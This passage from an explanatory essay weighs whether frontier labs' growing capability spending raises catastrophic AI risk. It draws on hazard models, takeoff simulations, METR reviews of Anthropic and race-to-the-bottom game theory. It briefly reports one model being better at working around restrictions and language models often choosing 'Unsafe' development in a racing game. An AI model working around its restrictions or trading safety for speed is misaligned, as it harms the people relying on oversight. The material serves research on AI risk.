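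The exponents may change over time. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that today's safety technologies could be weak compared with later ones, so that *ε* is far above *β* now but below it in the future. Estimates from past data would then be misleading about the future, which is the period people most need to know about. The critique concludes that the paper should shift readers' views on the exponents only a little.

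Estimates of *β* rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, finds it plausible that spending 1% more on reducing the risk would lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.01%, which means a *β* of at least 0.01. In his simulations, the most that spending could ever remove ranges from none to all of the risk, and spending a full year of GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of that removable part. At his baseline values, *β* is about 0.03 if society spends 1% of GDP on the problem and 0.27 if it spends 15.8%, the optimal amount in his model. These figures are for a whole society's spending, and a single lab's *β* could be quite different.

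Gan models one lab and assumes that, at a 5% safety share, half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, such as what it learns from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If the extra compute comes from customers and capability research keeps its pace, then under Gan's baseline numbers the hazard would be 10% lower after six months and 27% lower after 18 months than without the doubling. Those reductions correspond to a *β* of about 0.15 and 0.46, which rises as knowledge accumulates. Gan fitted the speed of learning to one group's guesses about risk, so this is also a worked scenario.

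Large's only advantage over Small is that it spends twice as much on safety. The lower *β* is, the less that extra spending reduces risk, and the less risk Large's capabilities spending can add before Large becomes the more dangerous lab. With *β* at 0.46, Large is safer only if *α* is below 0.10, and with *β* at 0.03, only if *α* is below 0.006.

Some evidence from real models suggests that *α* is above zero. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release to date, but also significantly more capable than any earlier one, which made it better at working around restrictions. The company thought the model probably posed more alignment-related risk than any of its previous releases. If so, the danger from extra capability outweighed the gain from better alignment. But this is one developer's judgement about one model, and it doesn't show how much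 either change cost.

The evidence on *β* from the same company is weaker still. In behavioural tests, Anthropic found a later model, Mythos 5, slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's budget was growing quickly at the time, so more money evidently doesn't guarantee a better result. But a model's behaviour in tests may not closely reflect the hazard, and Anthropic doesn't publish its safety spending on each model.

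### A year's spending and a lab's capability

Even with good estimates of both exponents, a lab's annual accounts wouldn't measure how dangerous it is, because its most capable model is the product of several years of work. If two labs each spend $10 billion on capabilities this year, the index gives them the same *C*, even if their earlier spending was very different. One may have spent $10 billion every year for five years, $50 billion in all. The other may have quadrupled its spending each year, for a five-year total of about $13 billion.

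Past spending isn't enough to tell which lab is safer either, because a dollar buys more progress in some years than in others. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A given amount of compute advances research ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the start, because the AI doing the research has improved. A lab could therefore become dangerous much faster without increasing its budget.

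The index fails most obviously for a lab that stops capability research altogether. Its *C*, properly measured, is zero, so its danger score is also zero for any positive *α*, even though its existing models can still hack a power grid or be stolen. Gan calls the danger that continues for as long as such models exist the state hazard, and the danger incurred in making each new advance the step hazard. Annual capabilities spending has more to do with the step hazard. Testing the models a lab already has is a better way to assess the state hazard.

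Aschenbrenner's own work has moved in this direction. The successor paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, makes the hazard depend on the level of technology and on policy:

*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the technology level instead of a safety amount, and *x* is the fraction of possible consumption that society keeps rather than gives up for safety. The exponents are also different, and both must be positive. If we apply this function loosely to the two labs, *x* is the share of the budget that doesn't go to safety, which is 0.97 for Large and 0.70 for Small. If Large also has the more advanced technology, it is more dangerous for every permitted value of the exponents, so there is no break-even to calculate. The argument that Large is safer therefore requires both a low *α* and a level of safety that depends on the dollars a lab spends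 on it, as in the 2019 function, rather than on the fraction of its resources that it gives up.

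## Does spending more on capabilities raise risk if the safety share stays the same?

It does if capabilities spending raises the hazard faster than safety spending lowers it. When a lab doubles its whole budget at a constant safety share, its capabilities spending and its safety amount both double. This multiplies the danger index used to compare Large and Small by

2^*α* / 2^*β* = 2^(*α* − *β*)

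With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling of spending raises the hazard by 41%. With the values swapped, each doubling lowers it by 29%, and with equal exponents the hazard doesn't change.

Even a small gap between the exponents matters at a lab that grows quickly. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.3, each doubling of the budget raises the hazard by only 7%. But at the fourfold annual growth rate in You's analysis of Anthropic's compute spending, a budget grows 64-fold in three years, which multiplies the hazard by 64^0.1, or about 1.5. To keep the hazard constant over that period, Large would have to raise its safety share from 3% to 11%.

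The index leaves out time. Its value is the same whether a doubled budget produces the next model in a year or in a month, although a month leaves far less time for safety research.

### A takeoff, month by month

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* follows a single lab through an 18-month takeoff. The lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the period.

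Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

Here *x* is the research share and *K* is the lab's total compute, so *xK* is the compute used for capability research. *φ*(*F*) is the productivity of the AI that helps with the research, and it rises tenfold over the period. The exponent *ε* is 0.5, so doubling research compute speeds up progress by 41%. A lab that halved its research share would finish in month 22.1, only 4.1 months late, because it would reach the later stages when it had more compute. If compute didn't grow, the same cut would delay the lab by 7.5 months.

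Meanwhile the lab builds up safety knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the hazard by *e*^(−*S*). With a 5% safety share, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, enough to halve the hazard about every eight months. After 18 months *S* is 1.55, and the hazard is 21% of what it would be without any safety knowledge.

The hazard in any month is

hazard = (*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*) × *e*^(−*S*)

The state hazard, *h*, builds up over time because each month brings new chances for misuse or loss of control. The step hazard, *k*, arises because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Suppose a lab takes four months to cross a range of capability where the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard adds up to 0.04. Leaving knowledge aside, the cumulative hazard is 0.08. If the lab crosses the same range in two months, the total state hazard falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and the step hazard stays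 at 0.04, so the cumulative hazard is 0.06. Moving faster reduces exposure to the state hazard, but it also leaves less time to learn.

At full speed, the probability of catastrophe in the scenario is 75%. Half of the cumulative hazard is state hazard, and three quarters of it comes in the second half of capability development.

These inputs are assumptions, and Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a stricter safety regime would lower the probability to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set the speed of safety learning. The 50/5/45 split and the tenfold rise in research productivity are Gan's own assumptions. The growth rate matches that of Anthropic's spending over the year to mid-2026, which is a fast case. Gan also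 runs the model with a starting probability of 25%, the figure Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

### A constant share of growing compute

The lab's 5% share buys eight times as much safety compute in month 18 as it did at the start. In Gan's baseline, this growth doesn't speed up learning at all, because learning depends on the safety share, *s*, through the multiplier

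*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

The first half is the learning that needs no dedicated compute.

Gan states this assumption without arguing for it. One possible defence is that safety experiments need more compute as models grow. If researchers can learn about a frontier model only by running experiments on it, and each experiment takes eight times as much compute as before, then eight times the compute allows only the same number of experiments. The defence is weaker for research on small models whose results carry over to large ones, because a bigger budget does allow more of those experiments.

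Whether growth at a constant share is dangerous depends largely on this assumption. Suppose the lab had twice as much compute throughout the takeoff period and still split it 50/5/45. Gan doesn't report this case, but it can be calculated from the equations. Capability research starts out 41% faster, and the takeoff period ends after 14.4 months instead of 18. The lab learns no more per month than before, so it finishes with *S* at 1.24, and the hazard at that point is 29% of the unprotected level instead of 21%. The state hazard has less time to build up, but the loss of knowledge outweighs this. The probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 82%, or from 25% to 30% in the lower case.

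Gan also tests a version where the amount matters, in which the half of safety learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the lab's total compute. By month 18, the lab gains safety knowledge almost twice as fast as at the start, and its probability of catastrophe at full speed is 59% instead of 75%. Doubling total compute raises the probability only to 61%, because it speeds up capability research and compute-based safety learning by the same factor. The lab has therefore learned just as much from its safety experiments by the time it reaches each level of capability. The risk still rises slightly because the lab has had less time to gain the safety knowledge that doesn't depend on compute.

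If all safety learning used compute in this way, doubling the lab's compute would lower the risk. The table compares the cases. Gan reports the 75% and the 59%, and the other figures follow from the same equations. The hazard in the top row is scaled so that the row also starts at 75%.

| How the lab gains safety knowledge | Probability of catastrophe with planned compute | With twice the compute |
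|---|---|---|
| It gains none | 75% | 72% |
| Half comes with time, half depends on the safety share | 75% | 82% |
| Half comes with time, half depends on the safety amount | 59% | 61% |
| All of it depends on the safety amount | 45% | 42% |

Spending growth at a constant safety share is most dangerous when safety research needs calendar time that money can't shorten. Some safety research probably does. A lab can run more experiments at once, but it can't watch how a model behaves over six months of use in less than six months.

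The baseline also makes speed look worse by assuming that AI raises the productivity of capability research tenfold over the takeoff period while the productivity of safety research stays flat. If AI agents sped up both kinds of work equally, the lab would learn much more in the later months, when most of the danger comes. Gan tests a threefold rise in safety productivity, but holds total knowledge at the end of a full-speed takeoff fixed, so the change only delays learning, and the probability of catastrophe rises slightly, to 78%. When safety research is 1.5 times as productive throughout, the probability is 51%.

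### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

To raise its safety share, a lab has to take compute from other uses. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, and judges each by how much it lowers the hazard for a given loss of customer services. Those services include both the compute customers get and the quality of the models they use, so slowing research reduces them too.

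In the main comparison, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If research keeps its 50% share, this limit allows a constant safety share of 14.8%, and the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

The same budget reduces risk more if the lab spends it early. In the best schedule that Gan finds without cutting research, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This lowers the probability from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower case. Knowledge gained early reduces the hazard in every later month. Early spending also takes less away from customers, because the lab has less compute and its models are weaker at that stage.

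The advantage of starting early relies partly on the assumption that how much a lab learns about safety depends on the share of its compute it spends on safety. In Gan's baseline, a lab that spends a third of its compute on safety learns as much in the first month as in the last, although a third is eight times as much compute by then. If learning depended on the amount instead, a lab would have more reason to save some of its safety work for later.

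Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each new level of capability, so near the constant 14.8% share, a point taken from research lowers the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers. But the delay also postpones better models and the day when capability research ends and its chips become available to customers.

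The choice therefore depends on how much of the lab's compute customers could use after the takeoff period. Gan calculates a funding threshold of 63.5%. The lab gives up less by taking extra safety compute from customers if they could use more than that share, and from capability research if they could use less. A lab that could switch all its research chips to serving customers would end up using 95% of its compute for them, so it should take the extra from customers now. A lab whose research chips are badly suited to serving customers might stay at 45%, and it should slow its research as well.

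With a budget this small, the choice of source matters little. Letting the best schedule cut research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. The source matters more when society is willing to give up more. If society accepts customers losing 69% of their services during the takeoff period, the best schedule that takes chips only from customers leaves a 30% probability of catastrophe. Cutting research too lowers this to 21% if customers can use all the freed chips afterwards, and to 14.5% if they can use none.

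If research takes more than 64% of a lab's compute, the lab loses less by taking extra safety compute from research than from customer services, however much compute customers can use. This is because a lab with that much research compute slows down only a little when it gives up a percentage point. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from slower capability research. But the 73% also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%. The answer also depends on how quickly extra services lose value to customers, and Gan chose that rate rather than measuring it.

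A more serious limitation is that the baseline counts only danger during the takeoff period, which amounts to assuming that an AI still under human control at the end could help keep its successors under control. Gan also runs a case in which the most capable models stay as dangerous as they were at the end of takeoff, except for reductions from growing safety knowledge. In that case, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 99.98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 99.25%. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore deserves little weight if the danger continues after takeoff.

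### When standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in the January 2026 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk, provided that stagnation isn't safe. Suppose the world's current technology carries a state hazard of 0.1% a year and a later level of technology would be safer. Each year spent getting there adds 0.1% to the cumulative hazard, so getting there twice as fast halves the hazard accumulated on the way. If step hazard is proportional to speed, going slowly doesn't reduce its total either, because the world takes the same steps in the end. Their model also lets a society sacrifice consumption for safety. People value extra consumption less as they get richer, so they have more reason to make that sacrifice, and faster growth makes them rich sooner.

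*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) extends this reasoning to superintelligent AI. It treats asteroid strikes as a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk, which occurs once. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, could then remove the remaining risks. Delay therefore prolongs exposure to those risks and raises the total risk unless people use the time to reduce the step risk.

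How much risk a delay adds depends on the size of the other risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses two estimates of the annual risk of extinction, 0.00016% from superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) and 0.00385% from domain experts. Even if the true figure were a hundred times the experts' estimate, a year's delay would add only about 0.4 percentage points of risk. In Gan's mildest case, racing at full speed carries a 5% probability of catastrophe, and a year's pause lowers it to 1.9%. So unless a pause achieves far less than Gan assumes, other risks of this size are a weak reason to hurry. The state hazard from AI models that already exist is a better reason.

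Speed helps only if it makes the dangerous period end sooner. *The Returns to Science* considers a case where faster science makes the danger start sooner, so the world spends an extra year in it. Speeding up science by a year would then have to lower annual extinction risk permanently by about 2% to break even, and one of the paper's calculations assumes a reduction of only 0.26%. For AI, whether speed helps depends on whether the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts. If it doesn't, a lab that reaches that point sooner faces the most dangerous models for longer.

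Gan's model includes the effect that Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on, so it can show when each side is right. With the safety share held at 14.8%, slightly faster research raises the cumulative hazard by leaving less time to learn and lowers it by shortening exposure. The first effect is more than five times as large as the second, so faster research raises the hazard overall. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as the model assumes, the second effect would be larger and faster research would lower the hazard. The two effects are equal when safety research is about 16% as productive as assumed.

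Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed therefore holds for a lab if the danger ends when the takeoff does and safety research either achieves little or speeds up along with capability research. Slowing down is safer if safety research works well but takes time, or if waiting carries little risk. The argument for speed becomes stronger as confidence in safety research falls, because a delay helps only if researchers can use the time to make AI safer.

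As Gan points out, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional, so in their analysis faster progress moves everything forward together. But a lab that doubles its compute at a 5% safety share speeds up AI capabilities far more than it speeds up the world's vaccines, legal institutions or willingness to pay for safety. For a single lab, it seems the less likely case that most of the danger comes from advancing too slowly, although the calculations with safety amounts show that the extra risk from growth could be small.

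### Does spending buy speed?

Growing capabilities spending can raise risk by speeding up progress, but only if the money has that effect. The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

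Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

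The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other labs do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

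If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, money might seem to matter little. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that reading. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so when AI makes them more productive, a sensible lab buys them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

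Suppose AI makes a lab's researchers twice as productive and the lab doubles their compute to match. Progress speeds up by 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2, with the extra labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and the extra compute a factor of 1.37. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same way attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. AI's share is then below half, as Tadepalli argues, but on this arithmetic so is research compute's.

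METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the question. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that the final training run comes after a long process of experiments, tests and models that the company never releases. A lab could greatly expand the compute for this earlier work while keeping the growth of its final runs steady.

The argument is weaker where it infers from Anthropic's incentives how much compute the company gave its researchers. If chips were scarce and research compute rose by a factor of only 1.41 when researchers became twice as productive, AI's contribution would be 57% instead of 44%. You's figure of fourfold annual growth doesn't show how much compute researchers got, because it covers all compute. Steady growth would also explain only steady progress, so research compute could account for a speed-up after October 2025 only if it grew faster than before.

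The two accounts differ less than they seem to about the effect of a bigger budget. AI labour runs on chips, so a lab that relies on it still needs more compute to move faster. If research compute doubles and labour stays fixed, progress is 37% faster under Greenblatt's formula and 41% faster under Gan's. Neither figure is a measurement of Anthropic, but if the true figure is close to these, a lab that quadruples its budget every year at a constant safety share is speeding up its progress a lot. According to METR's findings, progress can also accelerate faster than the budget does, because the AI doing the research keeps improving.

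### Does more capability mean more danger?

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, which a safety budget pays for.

This fairly directly supports the view that capability drives danger. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that protection shrinks with each more capable model. Safety spending would then have to make up the difference, and a budget that was adequate in July may not be enough, even if its share stays constant.

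A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), suggests that this may already have started to matter. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Both reviews are expert judgements about one company's models at one time. Neither gives a value for *α*, but they cast some doubt on using a single value. If models below some level of capability can't do much damage, *α* is close to zero there, and spending more on capabilities adds little immediate danger. Above that level, *α* could rise steeply. A lab could then grow for years at a constant safety share with hardly any increase in risk, and then see the risk jump within a few months without any change in its spending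 pattern.

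## How does one lab's total spending change what its rivals do?

When a lab spends more on capabilities, its rivals risk falling behind and may respond by moving money, chips and staff from safety to capabilities.

Suppose Large adds $1 billion to its $10 billion budget and keeps its safety share at 3%. With both exponents of the danger index at 1, Large's own score stays at 32.3. If Small reacts by cutting its safety share from 30% to 20%, its safety spending falls to $100 million, its other spending rises to $400 million, and its score rises 71%, from 2.3 to 4.0. The two labs' combined score rises by only 5%, because Small's score was low to begin with. If the rival were instead a second lab of Large's size, and it cut its safety share from 3% to 2%, the combined score would rise by 26%.

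These reactions are hypothetical. Economists and philosophers have built several models of why a lab might react this way, and the models differ on when it would.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

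score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and only that team can cause a disaster. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which both teams know, and an enmity of 1. If the leader takes full precautions, it scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The follower can beat that with any safety level below 0.7, so it drops to 0.69. The leader retakes the lead by dropping to just under 0.99, the follower cuts again, and so on until the follower has no precautions left. The follower then scores 0.5, and the leader has to lower its safety level to about 0.3 to stay ahead. The leader wins, and the chance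 of disaster is 70%. If neither team had cut its precautions, the leader would still have won, with no chance of disaster.

Lower enmity stops the cutting sooner. If the gap in capability is *Δ*, the follower can overtake a leader with safety level *s* only by going below *s* − *Δ*. That is worth doing as long as *s* − *Δ* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the follower's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader therefore settles at

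*s* = *Δ* / *e*

or at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%.

Teams in this model can't buy capability. If they could, the effect of extra spending on risk would depend on who spent it. With enmity at 1, a leader at 0.8 and a follower at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the follower raised its capability to 0.7, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and the chance would rise to 90%. If the leader instead went to 1.0, the gap would widen to 0.5 and the chance would fall to 50%. So a rich lab that spends to extend its lead is under less pressure to skimp on safety, while one that spends to catch up increases that pressure. But the model leaves out the danger from capability itself, which could easily outweigh the leader's extra caution.

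### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the chance of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these results when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
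| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column. When teams know nothing about capabilities, a small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or four. But the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely against four rivals. One exception is when capability counts for much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

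Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that the race is close, has a reason to cut its precautions. Teams without that information can't react this way.

These results depend on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the whole race. Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead models a contest in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. In this model, races are generally less dangerous when a lead is less decisive, because a lab gains less by cutting corners. Public information about capabilities also helps more often. Labs that discover they are far apart compete less, and this can outweigh the harm when close rivals discover how close they are. But the race becomes more dangerous if the model also lets the losers' AI cause harm, because the losers tend to be the weaker labs that cut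 corners most, and every lab is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

Sharing the winnings also reduces the pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model by having each firm promise to donate part of its winnings. If both teams in the two-team example pledged half of the prize to causes they valued as highly as their own success, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%, the same as if their enmity were halved.

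Several competing labs sell frontier models today, so coming second is still valuable. A winner-takes-all race is more plausible once AI does much of the research. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a lab with better internal models can develop the next ones faster, which might turn a modest lead into dominance. If labs expect this, they may race for the lead well before it happens.

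### When every lab gets richer

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which deals with budgets directly, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk that AGI leads to catastrophe, but it also delays AGI's arrival.

More firms make the race faster and riskier, as noted in the comparison of one Large with many Smalls. Giving every firm more money also brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below a critical level, and raises it if the number is above. Below that level, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above it, firms still race even though they can expect to lose from achieving AGI.

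An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and a catastrophe costs every firm 300. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, the winner expects 85 − 45 = 40. With a 30% risk, it expects 70 − 90 = −20. The expected gain and loss are equal at a 25% risk, so the critical number of firms is the number at which competition raises the risk to 25%.

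Now suppose five equal firms are racing, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and one considers dropping out. If it stays, it has a one in five chance of winning, so its expected prize is 70 / 5 = 14. Its expected loss from catastrophe is 90, for a total of −76. If it leaves and the others carry on as before, its expected total is −90. The firm does better by staying, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

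Wioletta Dziuda explains the choice in the same way in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "cancellation effect" for a similar result. In the example, the firm expects to lose 90 whether it races or leaves, so only the chance of the prize affects its decision. But the loss cancels only if the firm's choice hardly changes the risk. If leaving cut the risk from 30% to 28%, the firm would expect −84 from leaving and would still prefer to race. If leaving cut the risk below about 25%, it would do better to leave. A big lab is more likely than a small one to change the risk that much, so it has less excuse for saying that the race will go on without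 it.

The effect of money probably reverses because of what firms gain by hurrying. When AGI is worth having, a firm hurries both to beat its rivals and to get the benefits sooner. If all the firms are rich, AGI will come soon anyway, so a firm gains less from bringing it forward and has more reason to spend the extra money on safety. When AGI is worth less than nothing, firms value delay, which holds them back somewhat. But if all of them are rich, one firm's restraint delays AGI very little, so more of the money goes into speed.

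So a richer lab may be safer in a race with few competitors and more dangerous in a crowded one. But this result assumes that all the firms get richer together, so it doesn't cover the case where Large's budget doubles and Small's stays the same. The critical number also depends on the size of the prize, the size of the loss and how much safety spending achieves, and nobody knows these for AI. Even below that number, richer firms reach AGI sooner, so if safety research needs calendar time, some of the benefit of their larger safety budgets would be lost.

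### Cheaper compute for everyone, or for one lab

Cheaper compute has much the same effect as a bigger budget, because each lab can buy more of both safety and performance. Suppose again that both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper compute then makes the outcome less safe for two identical labs if doubling an AI model's performance cuts the odds of a safe outcome by more than half. It makes the outcome safer if doubling performance cuts those odds by less than half.

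For example, suppose that doubling performance cuts the odds of safety by 65%, and that the labs double their compute for both purposes. The odds of safety then fall by 16%. A lab that started with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 4 to 1) would end up with a 77% chance.

Jensen and colleagues found that giving a single lab a small discount on compute can reduce overall safety, while a very large discount brings the chance of disaster close to zero. With a large enough discount, rivals are practically unable to compete, so the favoured lab can stop chasing performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. That supports the idea that a lab with a large lead would be safe. But the result requires that labs value performance only because it helps them win. A lab whose customers pay for better models would have a reason to keep improving them even if no rival could compete.

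How rivals react also determines which lab an outsider should help. If better performance makes safety only slightly harder, giving the more productive lab cheap compute can backfire, because the weaker lab falls further behind and neglects safety to catch up. If it makes safety much harder, both labs are already neglecting safety, and helping the more productive one relieves some of the competitive pressure on it.

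Even giving resources to the more careful lab can raise the risk. Suppose one lab expects to lose twice as much in a disaster as its rival does. In some of the cases Jensen and colleagues calculated, a discount for that lab made the outcome less safe than the same discount for its rival. The less careful lab responds strongly to competition, and it may cut more safety than the careful lab can add. These findings come from solving the model numerically for a range of values and aren't mathematical proofs, but they show why a donor or government can't assume that money for a lab with a high safety share makes the world safer.

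### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants online, and each person played a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 points, or each received 50 if they tied.

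Winners and tied players could then lose everything. The probability of this was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only about 7 if it was 90%. Even in the 90% group, players often chose Unsafe.

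The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 of them. The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players didn't choose Unsafe any less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The findings about competition come from later, exploratory analyses. The clearest finding is that players tended to follow their opponents. In the simpler version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 2.3 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe. In the fullest version, where the effect could vary with the player's own last move and position, the odds were 1.8 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe. A different analysis that allowed for differences between pairs gave an odds ratio of only 1.3, at the edge of statistical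 significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left out the player's choice in the first round (*p* = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, so players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

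The experiment is stronger evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking than that they panic when they fall behind. An important difference from a real AI race is that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe would hurt every lab. Players also had no budgets, so they could react to what a rival did but not to how much it had to spend.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of choosing Unsafe was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

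In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. The pattern reversed when the prompt gave the company's executive one of the two highest levels on a scale of attitudes to risk. GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4-nano's position made almost no difference to how often it chose Unsafe.

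The models may not have been playing strategically. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood more, but their choices are weak evidence of how an AI system would act if it helped to run a lab.

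### When a rival's progress leads to caution

The racing models treat safety as a cost. But competition can push labs to be more careful about faults that customers notice, such as those that make a self-driving car unsafe.

A rival's progress can also make a lab wait. Choi and colleagues modelled two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it for longer. The products may share the same flaws, and each firm pays for only part of the harm it causes. If being first brings a large advantage, both firms may release too early, even though they would earn more by waiting. But if tests are poor and the products are very similar, competition delays releases, because each firm would rather let the other go first and learn from what goes wrong. The model covers only the timing of releases, so a lab could hold back one product and still spend heavily on building the next.

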